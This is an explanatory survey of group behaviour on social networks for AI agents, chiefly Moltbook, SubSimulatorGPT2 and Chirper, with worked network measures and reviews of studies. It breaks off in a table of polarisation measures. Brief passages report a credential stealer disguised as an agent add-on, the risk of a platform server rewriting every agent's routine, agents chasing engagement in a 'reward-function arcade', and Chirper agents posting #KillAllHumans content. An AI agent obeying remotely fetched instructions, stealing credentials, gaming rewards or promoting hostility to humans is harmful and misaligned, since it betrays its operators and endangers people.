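# Factions and group behaviour on social networks for AI agents: Chirper, Moltbook and their predecessors

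## How a social network for AI agents works

A social network for AI agents is a public website where programs write the posts and people are supposed to only read them. Each program is an agent, meaning that a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as posting or replying, without a person approving each one. The best known of these sites is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. Within days, people browsing it were reporting a religion, manifestos and plans for a private language. Whether these show agents forming groups depends largely on how posts on the site are produced.

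*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, by the software developer Willison (2026), describes the site's front page as it stood on 30 January. The page had the heading "A Social Network for AI Agents", the line "Humans welcome to observe", and two buttons, one for people and one for agents. It listed 32,912 agents, 2,364 forums (which Moltbook calls submolts), 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments, so fewer than one in ten agents had started a thread. In the submolt m/todayilearned, an agent explained how it could now wake, tap and scroll its owner's Android phone over the internet from a server. Willison found posts like this useful, but considered much of the rest "science fiction slop", with agents pondering consciousness and identity.

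Other posts were about the site. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reprints a post from 30 January warning that one of 286 add-ons for agents was a credential stealer disguised as a weather tool. A post from the next day complains that Moltbook has become a "reward-function arcade" in which loud accounts beat useful ones.

### From operator to post

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. The person who sets up an agent, called its operator, installs OpenClaw on a computer that stays switched on, links it to a messaging app, and picks a language model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This base model generates the agent's text and chooses its actions, and thousands of agents may share the same one.

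The operator can then describe the agent's character and rules in a text file called SOUL.md, the persona file. The agent reads this file at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a research group that runs such agents. If the operator writes nothing, the agent gets a default persona. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the default text, which opens "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and encourages opinions and disagreement. This text may be why an agent muses about what it is becoming or picks a quarrel.

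To join Moltbook, an agent's operator sends it a link to the site's skill file, SKILL.md, and asks it to follow the instructions. In OpenClaw, a skill is a file of plain-language instructions for a task. Moltbook's contains commands for registering an account, reading and writing posts, and creating forums through the site's programming interface, which programs can use without opening a web page. The agent registers and sends back a claim link, and the operator proves ownership with a tweet. The tweet links the account to a person but cannot establish who writes the posts. A security researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) saw no way to tell an agent's post from that of a person posing as one.

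An assistant becomes a regular poster through its heartbeat, a timer that wakes it at intervals to work through a checklist. The *Heartbeat* page of OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins. Moltbook's skill file adds the site to this routine, and at each visit the agent fetches a second file from Moltbook's server and follows it. When Willison looked, the interval between visits was four hours or more. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February. Because every agent fetches the checklist afresh, whoever controls the server can change every agent's routine overnight, which Willison thought alarming.

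Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen agents on the live Moltbook site for a week in spring 2026, using their own checklist, which gives a fair picture of what an agent does each time it wakes. The agent checks its notifications and answers comments on its own posts. It fetches the 25 newest posts, picks three and comments on them. It upvotes posts, follows accounts it has upvoted several times, writes a post of its own if it has something to add, and records the time of the visit. When the agent posts or comments, Moltbook may give it an arithmetic puzzle in garbled text, a test introduced in February to keep people out. The agent has five minutes to solve it, and Moltbook suspends the account after ten failures. The agent starts the checklist again twenty minutes later. An agent run this way mostly encounters other agents through a list of recent posts.

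### Four sources of what an agent writes

So a post can have four sources: the base model, the operator, the platform's instructions, and the posts of other agents.

An agent's behaviour depends partly on its underlying model. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* notes that Anthropic's Claude, which powers many of the agents, has a documented tendency to spiral into talk of consciousness when talking to other instances of itself. That probably explains much of the philosophy visitors saw. When Wilson and colleagues gave four agents the same default persona but different models, the average post or comment ranged from 96 words with GPT 5.4 to 216 with Claude Opus 4.7.

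The same researchers then kept the model fixed and changed the persona file to show how an operator can influence an agent. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words, and one told to explain things averaged 261. A third, the "Contrarian", used phrases of disagreement at three times the rate of the agent with the default file. Each condition had only one agent, so it is unclear how much two agents with the same file would have differed, and it is unsurprising that an agent told to speak rarely wrote little. Visitors to the site can see an agent's posts but not its persona file. Operators can also type requests to their agents at any time. According to the German broadcaster DW, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks these requests probably range from "post about whatever you want" to naming a specific topic.

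Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity on Moltbook before and after each change to the platform's instruction files. On 8 February Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and average first-day activity fell from 33 actions to 4. Around 1 March it added a checklist warning agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts dropped by 48%. Other things were changing on the site in those weeks, and only four days of data follow the March change, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

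The forum m/general held 63% of all posts, mainly because every posting example in the instruction files named it. Automated token promotion added more posts. The concentration of posts there is therefore not evidence that the agents shared a preference for the forum.

Only other agents' posts can create group dynamics. If a thousand agents praise the same idea because they share a base model or because the checklist suggested the topic, they would have praised it without seeing the feed. Evidence of group behaviour must show that an agent wrote something after reading other agents' posts that it would not have written otherwise. Even then, a person may have written the earlier post, in which case the agents are following a human lead.

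### What would count as a faction

Agreement of that kind is still a long way from a faction. A group of accounts deserves the name if it passes four tests:

- Its members have denser ties (replies, follows, votes) with each other than with outsiders.
- They share a position that other accounts on the site reject.
- Membership lasts, so that mostly the same accounts belong from one month to the next.
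- Members favour one another or act together, for instance by voting as a block.

A named forum does not pass any of these tests by itself. An agent can create one with a single request, and its name may not match its content. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no travel content in m/travel, and 36% of the 5,400 forums in their data contained exactly one post. A busy forum is not much better evidence, because agents that post in m/philosophy, for example, may never reply to each other, agree on anything or come back the next day.

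An agent that starts each session blank can hardly stay loyal to anyone unless it finds a reminder in its files or the feed. Wilson and colleagues suggest that memory makes agents settle into habitual forums, but their results leave the question open. Of their two cautious agents, the one without memory posted in eleven forums and the one with memory in four. Of their two freer agents, the one without memory posted in five and the one with memory in eight.

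### The measures, on six invented agents

Researchers use a few measures to describe groups on these sites, which can be illustrated with six agents. Suppose agents A to F are arguing over whether agents should delete their logs. By Monday, each has replied to one or two of the others. During the week, C changes sides, but no agent replies to anyone new.

| Agent | Has replied to | Monday | Sunday |
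|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | delete | delete |
| B | A, C | delete | delete |
| C | A, D | keep | delete |
| D | E | keep | keep |
| E | D, F | keep | keep |
| F | A, D | keep | keep |

Ten of the 30 possible directed ties (6 × 5) exist. On Sunday, one camp is A, B and C, and the other is D, E and F. Within the camps, 8 of the 12 possible ties exist, a density of 67%, compared with 2 of 18, or 11%, between the camps.

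**Homophily** is the tendency of similar accounts to connect. On Monday, when C was still on the other side, 7 of the 10 ties (70%) joined agents on the same side, compared with 14 in 30 (47%) expected by chance. By Sunday, after C had switched, 8 of the same 10 ties (80%) did, compared with 12 in 30 (40%) expected by chance. The excess over chance grew from 23 to 40 percentage points, although no agent made a new connection that week. A snapshot taken on Sunday would suggest that agents had connected with others already on their side, but C changed sides after its connections had formed.

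C may instead have switched because of **social influence**, a change in an account's behaviour caused by exposure to other accounts. Four agents supported keeping the logs on Monday. C and F had replied to A, an opponent, and C switched but F did not. D and E had replied only to their own side, and neither switched. The switching rates were therefore 50% and 0%, an apparent effect of 50 percentage points. Four agents are too few to show much, and a larger sample alone would not rule out other causes, such as C's operator, who may have rewritten the persona file on Wednesday. Counting replies also underestimates exposure when an agent reads 25 posts and answers three. To isolate influence, a researcher has to decide at random which agents see which posts.

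**Reciprocity** is the share of directed ties that run both ways. A and B have replied to each other, and so have D and E, so 4 of the 10 ties are reciprocated, or 40%. Reciprocity can also be measured as the share of linked pairs that are mutual, which here is 2 of 8, or 25%. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 3.3% for Moltbook, from 1,151,825 directed ties and 18,855 reciprocal pairs. Those counts give 3.3% only if each reciprocal pair counts as two ties; counting each pair once gives 1.6%.

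**Reply depth** is the number of steps between a comment and the original post. If agent A posts and B, C and F each comment on the post, their comments are at depth 1. A's reply to B is at depth 2, and B's reply to that is at depth 3. The average depth of the five comments is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 1.6. If A had not replied to B, the thread would be flat, with three comments addressed to A and no answers.

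By Sunday, A, B and C have dense ties and share a position that D, E and F reject. This evidence shows only that they are a cluster with a shared opinion. C joined just that week, so it is too early to tell whether membership will last, and the ties don't show whether the three favour one another, because a reply can be hostile.

### Moltbook's history and size

Accounts of Moltbook's launch date differ by a day or so. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gives 27 January 2026, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts posts from that day, while other accounts give the 28th. According to Platformer, Schlicht bought a small computer, installed OpenClaw on it, and told the resulting agent what sort of site he wanted. The site's counters rose very fast after the launch.

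| Date in 2026 | Registered agents | Posts | Comments | Forums | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 32,912 | 3,130 | 22,046 | 2,364 | Willison |
| Early February | 1.5 million | over 124,000 | | nearly 15,000 | Platformer |
| Mid-February | over 2.8 million | over 1.5 million | over 12 million | about 17,900 | Chen and colleagues |
| 29 March | | 2,364,747 | 14,283,289 | 20,479 | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
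| 6 June | 2,895,874 | | | | Moltbook's front page |

Posts drew fewer comments as the site's totals rose. Chen and colleagues found an average of 31.7 comments per post up to 6 February and 1.7 in the week from 10 February. On 10 March Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying the site. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) reported that Schlicht and his business partner Ben Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, on undisclosed terms. It also reported that Meta's spokesperson had praised their "always-on directory" for connecting agents.

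The number of registered agents is almost useless as a measure of population, because one request creates an account and some 17,000 people owned the first 1.5 million. In June the front page of the site, which was still running in the autumn, listed 206,839 agents as human-verified, about 7% of those registered. Verification means only that an owner has claimed the account. The October 2026 version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The number of active agents in that study is probably the best guide to how many have ever taken part. Far fewer are present at any one time. Of the agents with at least five actions in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when collection ended on 9 March. Two days is a short silence to count as departure,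 although an agent on a half-hourly heartbeat would miss nearly a hundred turns in that time.

Counts of Moltbook posts depend on who collected them and when. Chen and colleagues found roughly 4,000 posts on a full day in the week from 10 February, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a surge on 11 and 12 February to 148,897 posts in a day. Moltbook was deleting spam in bulk that month, which may account for much of the difference.

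## Bot-only forums before 2023

Forums where only bots post predate Moltbook by about ten years. Reddit consists of user-run topic forums called subreddits. In June 2015, a Reddit administrator who posts as Deimorz opened r/SubredditSimulator, where each bot imitated a different subreddit. Know Your Meme's *Subreddit Simulator* traces the idea to a script that another administrator had released that March, and reports that the forum had more than 250 bots by September.

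The bots generated text with Markov chains, which choose each word at random from the words that followed the previous one or two in the source text. If "my cat" occurs ten times in the posts of r/cats, seven times before "sleeps" and three times before "bites", the program continues "my cat" with "sleeps" 70% of the time and "bites" 30% of the time.

Long sentences drift because the program looks back only a word or two. The Daily Dot's *Behold the recursive weirdness of a subreddit made entirely of bots* (2015) quotes a thread title that opens with "a pizzeria that only serves food made by two different parasites" and ends with burritos in a pneumatic tube. According to the same article, at 58 minutes past every hour the software started a thread in the name of a randomly chosen bot, and every three minutes a bot could comment on the newest thread. Reddit's moderation program kept people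 out. Unlike Moltbook's agents, Deimorz's bots could not choose which posts to answer.

The forum had its first political quarrel within days. Reddit had just banned several subreddits for harassment, and angry users were filling the site with attacks on its chief executive, Ellen Pao. VICE's *Even the Bots on This Reddit Simulator Are Full of Hate Today* found the bots' posts full of the same attacks and explained that the bots were recycling what people had posted elsewhere on the site. One post seemed to ask why the subreddits had gone, and the reporter joked that the bots were getting "a bit reflective".

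The Daily Dot reported a similar example from the bot for r/MensRights, which once wrote "Most of the anti-feminism on this sub is an echo chamber". In one of its most popular posts, the same bot complained that feminism has made men's rights advocacy illegal in many countries. A Markov chain can produce both this complaint and the apparent criticism of its own side because it stores only which words tend to follow which.

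### How SubSimulatorGPT2 generated a thread

In 2019 a Reddit user called disumbrationist opened a successor, r/SubSimulatorGPT2, using GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced that February. GPT-2 also generates text a piece at a time, but it bases each piece on hundreds of preceding words, so its comments can stay on a subject. The creator's pinned post, *What is this?*, explains the mechanism in detail.

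For each subreddit, disumbrationist downloaded up to about 500,000 comments from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, along with the titles, links and texts of threads. Each subreddit's material went into one text file, usually 80 to 120 megabytes, with the most popular material first. Labels marked where each item began and ended and whether it was a thread's opening post, a direct comment on that post, or a reply to a comment.

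The model also had to learn from the labels who was answering whom, since plain text does not show this. Every item on Reddit has an ID, and disumbrationist began each comment with the ID of the item it answered and ended it with the comment's own ID. If a reply came directly after the comment it answered, the same ID appeared at the end of the comment and the start of the reply. These two copies were close together, so the model had a chance of learning the pattern even if it could see only a short stretch of text.

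disumbrationist then took a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained a separate copy on each file, usually for about 20,000 steps. Each copy became the bot for one subreddit. The list eventually reached 130.

In a thread mixing several bots, the program might first draw r/cats at random and give the r/cats model the label for an opening post, from which the model would generate a title and text. It might then draw r/Bitcoin, give that model the cat post followed by the label for a direct comment, and publish the output under the r/Bitcoin bot's name. For a reply, it would draw a third subreddit and give that model the opening post, the comment to be answered and the label for a reply. disumbrationist kept the threads shallow because deeper replies were less coherent and sometimes had broken labels.

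So a random draw decided which bot spoke next, and the program decided which comment it answered. The model's only contribution was the wording.

Mixed threads made up a quarter of the regular output. In the rest, which disumbrationist found more coherent, the program kept the subreddit it had drawn for the opening post and used one model for the whole discussion. A new thread appeared every 20 to 30 minutes.

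There were also occasional "hybrid" threads, which combined a subreddit's model with one trained on other writing, such as H. P. Lovecraft's or the Bible. The program blended the two models' probabilities for each next word, using a weight that disumbrationist set to control how strongly the bots sounded like their subreddit. At equal weights it was sometimes hard to tell which subreddit the comments were imitating, so disumbrationist came to prefer about 30% for the other writing.

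On 12 January 2020 disumbrationist replaced the separate models with a single one, the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), trained on material from all the subreddits. The bots kept their names, but the same model then generated all sides of their arguments, presumably steered by a subreddit label. Many Moltbook agents similarly share a base model.

### Threads that looked like arguments

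Journalists noticed the forum in June 2019 and mostly described it as a place where bots quarrel. The A.V. Club's *Turns out a Reddit filled entirely with bots* found circular arguments and "little sniping insults" about cats, films and food. *There's a subreddit populated entirely by AI personifications of other subreddits*, gotcha!'s repost of a Verge article, invited people to watch the r/Bitcoin bot argue with the bot for r/ShittyFoodPorn, a forum for pictures of bad meals.

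The best documented of these arguments is a thread titled "There is nothing wrong with buying a used car", quoted in Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019). The post begins by saying that it isn't right to just buy a used car, and another bot replies, "That's the dumbest thing I have ever read". The post contradicts its own title, so there was hardly a position to disagree with, even though the exchange reads like a disagreement. The program had prompted the second bot for a reply, and an insult is a fairly likely reply on Reddit.

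In Engadget's other example, the r/atheism bot replied to a post about cutting warehouse workers' Christmas bonuses with a rant against Donald Trump. The exchange may have come from either the 2015 or the 2019 forum, because the article conflates the two, calling the older bots neural networks and then quoting their moderator on Markov chains. If it came from the older forum, the post probably had no influence on the rant. The Daily Dot wrote in 2015 that the bots there "don't really interact with each other" even when they reply.

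Engadget also reproduces a tweet by the research scientist Janelle Shane, who wrote that the bots "keep trying to ban each other's posts". Reddit's threads are full of moderators' warnings and notices of removed comments, and a model trained on them generates such notices too, so the attempted bans may not show bots excluding opponents as factions do. disumbrationist told a reader of another GPT-2 simulation that a comment marked as removed had not actually been removed, because the model had generated the mark.

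In July 2019 a commenter under Boing Boing's *Computerphile explains the fascinating AI storyteller, GPT-2* (2019) linked to a thread as a sign that the forum was becoming self-aware. The commenter, probably half joking, compared this to the origin of Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. Reddit users constantly write about Reddit, bots and themselves, and the models learned those habits. According to The Verge's article, the bots attributed invented quotations to one another and linked to videos that did not exist. The article also mentions a thread in which every bot asked whether it was the asshole, in imitation of r/AmItheAsshole, where people post to ask that question.

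### Inherited sides

SubSimulatorGPT2's reply network would have looked highly tribal. If all threads had the same number of replies and every subreddit was equally likely to be drawn, about 75% of replies would have stayed within one subreddit, three quarters by design and 1 in 130 of the rest by chance. If the program had drawn a bot at random for every reply, the figure would have been 0.8%. The whole difference comes from disumbrationist's preference for coherent threads. Since each subreddit had only one bot, the replies within a subreddit were a bot replying to itself. A faction would have needed ties between different bots, and the program drew those at random.

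The bots came closer to passing the test of a shared position. They reproduced the voices of real communities that reject each other's views, and a reader could often guess which subreddit a comment imitated. But a bot could copy a community's voice without its opinions. The Verge's article describes a link posted by the r/Conservative bot, with a convincing but false address at the right-leaning *Telegraph* and a headline accusing Israel of beating Palestinian children. The newspaper fits the subreddit, but its members would be unlikely to share that headline. The model seems to have learned how they post links better than which side they take.

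Bots stayed in their groups only because they could not leave. Generating a comment does not alter a model, and the program kept no record of past threads. A bot might agree with an opponent's comment in one thread, but this had no effect on the next. A bot could change sides, as agent C did during the week in the earlier example, only if disumbrationist retrained it on different text. Bots also could not favour their allies, because they did not choose whom they answered. Chirper, a later social network for AI agents, gave its accounts both a memory and a choice of actions.

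SubSimulatorGPT2 is therefore not an example of factions forming, but it is a useful comparison for later sites because it shows how much apparent group conflict can come from training data and a random draw alone.

### Successors

Another forum, r/SubSimGPT2Interactive, let people join in and run their own bots. *The Imperial Haiku Commission Approves This Message* (Whelan-Shamy and Carlon, 2023) is an ethnographic study of this forum, which it calls "Subreddit Simulator", though it is not the 2015 forum of that name. Operators often trained a bot on several subreddits to give it a character. Chess-GPT2 learned from two chess forums and r/highIQsociety, and Conspiracy_GPT2 from forums about conspiracies and aliens. When a bot asked about alternatives to socialism, Conspiracy_GPT2 replied that there is a method to everything and "You're not going to see it", while Chess-GPT2 replied that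 there is no need for a society of people who don't work.

The study's title comes from a phrase that spread among the bots. A bot called Urist_Chensusaku posted "Dear comrades, Imperial Haiku Commission approves this message". No such commission exists, but other bots repeated the name and commented on it. Whelan-Shamy and Carlon regard the result as lore that the bots made together.

This is better evidence of bots affecting one another than anything on SubSimulatorGPT2, because the other bots were unlikely to come up with the name on their own. However, it could have spread simply because a model that receives a thread as its prompt tends to reuse odd phrases from it. Some bots were also trained on text by other bots, so their models could have learned the phrase that way, and people posting in the same threads could have spread it too. The study does not separate these routes, and a running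 joke that everyone shares does not show that the bots split into factions.

Whelan-Shamy and Carlon report only one exclusion, and it concerned politics. Uncle-Joe-Bot, a bot trained on r/The_Donald, r/Incels, r/Conservative and r/Conspiracy, had been banned from the forum by the end of 2020. They write that bots sometimes helped with moderation but that people set the forum's limits, including a rule that bots need verification. They give no sign that the other bots united against Uncle-Joe-Bot.

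*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) uses the histories of 3,389 Reddit bots to map which ones posted in the same places. In 2021, when Reddit's bot population was at its peak, four communities of GPT-2 bots stood out from the main mass of the network. They were SubSimulatorGPT2, its interactive sibling, a third simulation called r/CoopandPabloPlayHouse, and r/CoopandPabloArtHouse, a showcase for generative models.

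These clusters show that operators had placed their bots in the same forums, but they do not establish that the bots formed social groups. If one bot posts 100 times in a subreddit and another posts 40 times, the method gives them a tie of 40 there, even if neither ever replied to the other. Sun and colleagues, who did not examine actual replies, call this the maximum number of encounters the two could have had.

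By 2024 the GPT-2 communities had largely dissolved, and only the interactive forum, which admitted people, had grown. Some of its enthusiasts also set up a branch on Lemmy, a network of independent Reddit-like sites. One sample post on *SubSimGPT2Interactive on Lemmy* accidentally includes the labels that marked each new speaker in the training text. In the post, a single bot wrote both a declaration of love and the reply to it, with a label before each.

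Activity on the branch later fell. In a discussion that the Lemmy user brucethemoose started, one moderator wrote that the other seemed to have stopped running bots there, probably partly because so few people interacted with them.

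## Chirper: like-minded clusters and political division

Chirper was a Twitter-like site for AI agents. Unlike the bots on SubSimulatorGPT2, its agents could choose whom to follow and answer. Alex Taylor and Stephan Minos opened it in April 2023. According to Fry Guy, in *SOCIAL MEDIA FOR AI BOTS*, they had the idea over beers while discussing what a society of AIs would look like. Boing Boing's *chirper is a social network for artificial intelligences* (April 2023) described it as a network with "no humans allowed", where people could take part only by creating an AI account and letting it act on its own.

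The founders seem to have cared more about lively conversation than accuracy. Behind The Bots, a podcast that interviewed both of them, reports that Chirper was developing its own language models for humour, conflict and argument, and deliberately accepted worse scores on tests of correctness. Some of the quarrels on the site may therefore have resulted from how the company designed its models.

About nine months after Chirper's launch, the company announced a change of direction in a blog post, *From AI Social Network to Simulated AI World*. Its Product Hunt page describes a world where AI characters "live, work and play". In October 2025 AIChief, a directory of AI tools, still listed Chirper as a 3D world with social features. Most of the research on Chirper covers its first year, when it was still a social network.

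### How an agent found its company

To create an agent, a person wrote a short description of a character. The language model expanded this into a backstory, which the platform included in the agent's prompts. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) describes what the agents did in the site's first weeks, when most of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

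Each time the platform activated an agent, it gave the agent its backstory and relevant memories of its earlier posts and actions. The agent could write a post, search the web, look up posts by keyword, list trending posts, see where others had tagged it, or read the accounts it followed. The platform then showed it 20 posts drawn at random from a pool of up to 50, with ten each from the agent's own searches, its mentions, the accounts it followed, the most popular posts and the whole site. The agent picked one to three of these and, for each, chose whether to like or dislike the post, follow or unfollow its author, or mention the author in a new post.

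When the pool was full, only about four of the 20 posts were a random sample of the site. An agent that searched for "anime" would find anime fans in its feed, follow some of them, and then see more of their posts. It could end up in an anime cluster even if it chose at random from what it was shown. The feed made similar accounts easier to find, though nobody had told the agents to prefer them.

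*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the platform also kept a short text summary of whether an agent's past encounters with another had gone well or badly, so an agent could in principle remain loyal or hold a grudge.

Fadaei and colleagues also write that people lost control of an agent once they had created it. However, *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature that let creators direct their agents to comment on specific posts. Chirper may have added this feature later, but it means that a comment wasn't always the agent's own choice.

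### Clusters by language and subject

Chirper said in an early press release that communities of agents were already forming. Researchers tested this with company data on the first 28 days, covering 33,299 agents and 312,969 follows, likes, dislikes and mentions. They linked agents that had engaged with each other and used an algorithm to find groups with dense internal ties. To check whether the groups could have arisen by chance, they shuffled the ties 1,000 times, keeping each agent's number of ties the same, and ran the algorithm again.

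Language divided the site most clearly. The site had no separate communities after a week, but by day 28 it had three, with 19,775, 11,894 and 1,630 members. These largely matched the agents' main languages (English, Chinese, Japanese and others), with an association of 0.78 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). This is to be expected, since an agent writing in Japanese will probably search in Japanese and find Japanese posts.

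The evidence for clustering by subject is weaker. Among the 17,746 agents that mostly used English, the algorithm found 27 communities on day 7 and only 5 on day 28. Eighteen of the original 27 didn't reliably reappear when He and colleagues reran the algorithm. Agents' posts were closer in content to their own community's average than to the average of all English-language agents, but by at most a third of a standard deviation. The correlation between how often two agents engaged with each other and how much their posts differed in content was between −0.013 and −0.024. Nearly all pairs had never engaged, which keeps the correlation low, but the effect is still small.

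James He and his colleagues conclude that the agents mimicked human homophily. As the paper discloses, James He co-founded a company that sells consumer simulations made from AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The agents did cluster, but it's unclear how much of this came from their preferences and how much from the feed.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers a much longer period on the site, from April 2023 to May 2024, with 7 million English posts by about 32,000 agents. Hashemi and Macy used a language model to convert each post into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the lists for each agent. They measured the similarity of two agents as the cosine of the angle between their average lists, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and around 0 if they have nothing in common.

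By this measure, agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community as to 100 randomly chosen outsiders. That similarity could have arisen after the agents connected, so Hashemi and Macy also measured similarity at the time of following. On average, agents were 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to those they didn't. The ratio was above 1 in every month, which is good evidence of homophily. Hashemi and Macy describe the result as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar accounts, but their appendix shows that the figure compares average similarities, not the odds of a follow.

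Fadaei and colleagues found homophily in how masculine or feminine the agents' language was. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to give each of 20,080 English-language agents a weekly score for its posts over 52 weeks, from 0 for the most masculine language to 100 for the most feminine. Individual agents' scores rose and fell, but in every week agents linked by a follow had more similar scores than linked agents in randomly rewired versions of the network.

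These scores probably reflect subject matter as well as style. One agent scored 20 for a week of posts about extreme sports, and the scoring model's explanations mention hobbies, adventure and competition. If agents that post about sports follow each other, the network will look sorted by gender even if no agent responds to gender.

Agents' preference for following similar accounts also changed over the year. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in score reduced the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. In weeks 17 to 32, agents were slightly more likely to follow accounts with different scores, and near the end of the year the preference for similar ones returned. Agents could unfollow, but the data contain no unfollows, so every tie counts as permanent. The data therefore can't show whether the same agents stayed together.

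### Chirper beside Mastodon

Zhu and colleagues compared Chirper with Mastodon, another Twitter-like network, whose users are people. They collected 7.8 million posts and comments by 65,856 Chirper agents, and 16 million posts from 2024 on Mastodon's largest server.

The agents often addressed accounts that did not exist. Zhu and colleagues found 232,858 mentions of accounts outside their dataset, checked the profile pages, and found no such account for 232,468 of them, or 99.83%. In their summary, they describe 99.83% of all mentions as false, but they checked only names missing from their data. Some of the errors were trivial, as when agents writing in Chinese, Japanese or Korean ran a real account's name into the next word and produced a name that nobody had. Others were random strings of characters, one of them 521 characters long. These mentions created no ties because there was no account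 to answer or follow back.

Chirper's follow network was less clustered than Mastodon's. Zhu and colleagues measured this with the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of an account's contacts that are linked to each other. The average was 0.095 on Chirper and 0.149 on Mastodon.

On Chirper, 76% of agents belonged to a single block in which every agent could reach every other through chains of follows, compared with 26% of users on Mastodon. Separate camps would tend to produce the opposite, with many links inside small groups and few between them. Part of the difference may come from how Zhu and colleagues gathered the data. They found many of the agents by tracing follows and comments between accounts, which favours well-connected accounts, but found Mastodon's users through the server's public timeline.

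Chirper resembled human networks in how often agents followed each other back. Hashemi and Macy found that 42.8% of follows were mutual, similar to Twitter and above Moltbook's 3.3%.

Abuse was uncommon on Chirper but more frequent in comments on abusive posts. Li, Yang and Zhao, in *Are you in a Masquerade* (2023), found that more than 97% of early content was non-toxic and that a small number of accounts produced much of the rest. Zhu and colleagues found that an average of 16.7% of the comments on an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% on other posts. The abusive comments also resembled the posts they answered, which suggests that the agents were partly repeating those posts. Still, five in six abusive comments appeared under non-abusive posts.

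*Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) examined whether exposure to toxic posts has a lasting effect on agents, treating posts as stimuli and comments as responses. It counted an agent as exposed to a post only if the agent visibly interacted with it. Accumulated exposure to toxic posts predicted later toxic replies. However, an agent with a hostile backstory might seek out hostile posts and write hostile replies, which would produce the same pattern even if exposure had no effect.

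The abusive agents don't appear to have formed groups. On average, agents whose output was at least one-fifth abusive had more followers than other agents (33 against 29) but followed fewer accounts (26 against 29), and their contacts were less likely to be linked to each other. Using a separate toxicity score, Hashemi and Macy also found that toxic agents on Chirper were less inclined to connect with each other than toxic people on Twitter are.

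### For and against humans

Agents on Chirper were divided over humans, the seventh most popular topic in Hashemi and Macy's data. Hashtags included #SaveHumanity and #KillAllHumans, where posts referred to a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration". Under #AIRights, agents called for equality between AI and humans and described the relationship as symbiotic.

#AIRights appeared in April 2023 and eventually involved 1,833 agents, about 6% of the total. #KillAllHumans appeared a month later and involved 91, about 0.3%. Hashemi and Macy traced each hashtag to the agent that started it and found that the #AIRights originator had 71 followers, almost twice the average, while the #KillAllHumans originator had 9. They suggest that #AIRights spread further because its originator was better connected. This is plausible, but they have only two cases, and the slogans differ in other ways. For example,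 a model trained to be harmless is presumably more likely to produce posts calling for AI rights than posts calling for extermination.

Hashemi and Macy also classify both hashtags as novel topics that agents came up with themselves, because the hashtags have little connection to the backstories. But a topic missing from the backstories can still be in the model's training data. "Kill all humans" is a catchphrase of Bender, the robot in the cartoon *Futurama*, and rights for machines are a common theme in science fiction.

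To measure opinion more widely, Hashemi and Macy used GPT-4o mini to label each post about humans as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), then averaged the labels for each agent. The averages clustered near −1 and +1, which they interpreted as two poles of opinion.

Averages over few posts tend to be extreme anyway. An agent that mentioned humans once can score only −1, 0 or +1, while an agent with six positive posts and four negative ones scores 0.2. The more agents have only one or two posts on the subject, the more extreme the community will look. Hashemi and Macy required at least five posts per agent for politics, but they describe no minimum for posts about humans.

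Even if the poles are real, they show only that some agents held a position others rejected. Hashemi and Macy did not measure whether agents hostile to humans followed each other more than they followed other agents, or whether the same agents were still hostile months later. The only thing they report either side doing together is using a hashtag.

### Liberals and conservatives

Researchers have measured both the political opinions of Chirper's agents and the ties between them. Hashemi and Macy selected 168,591 posts that contained at least one of 253 political terms. Three versions of GPT-4o mini, prompted to judge as a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, each labelled every post. The majority label stood, and two graduate students settled the cases without one. About 60% of the posts were unusable, for instance because a political term appeared in a non-political sentence. The rest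 comprised 42,627 liberal, 16,548 conservative and 7,106 moderate posts.

The researchers scored each agent by averaging the scores of its posts and kept those with at least five political posts and a clear leaning. This left 1,988 agents, 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative. They applied four measures of division to the follows among these agents, and the results seem to contradict each other.

| Measure | What it counts | Chirper | People |
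|---|---|---|---|
| Same-group ratio | Ties within a camp, divided by the number expected from the camps' sizes | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Cross-group ratio | Ties between camps, divided by the number expected from their sizes | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Assortativity | Excess of same-side ties over chance, given how many ties each camp has | 0.13 | 0.58 |
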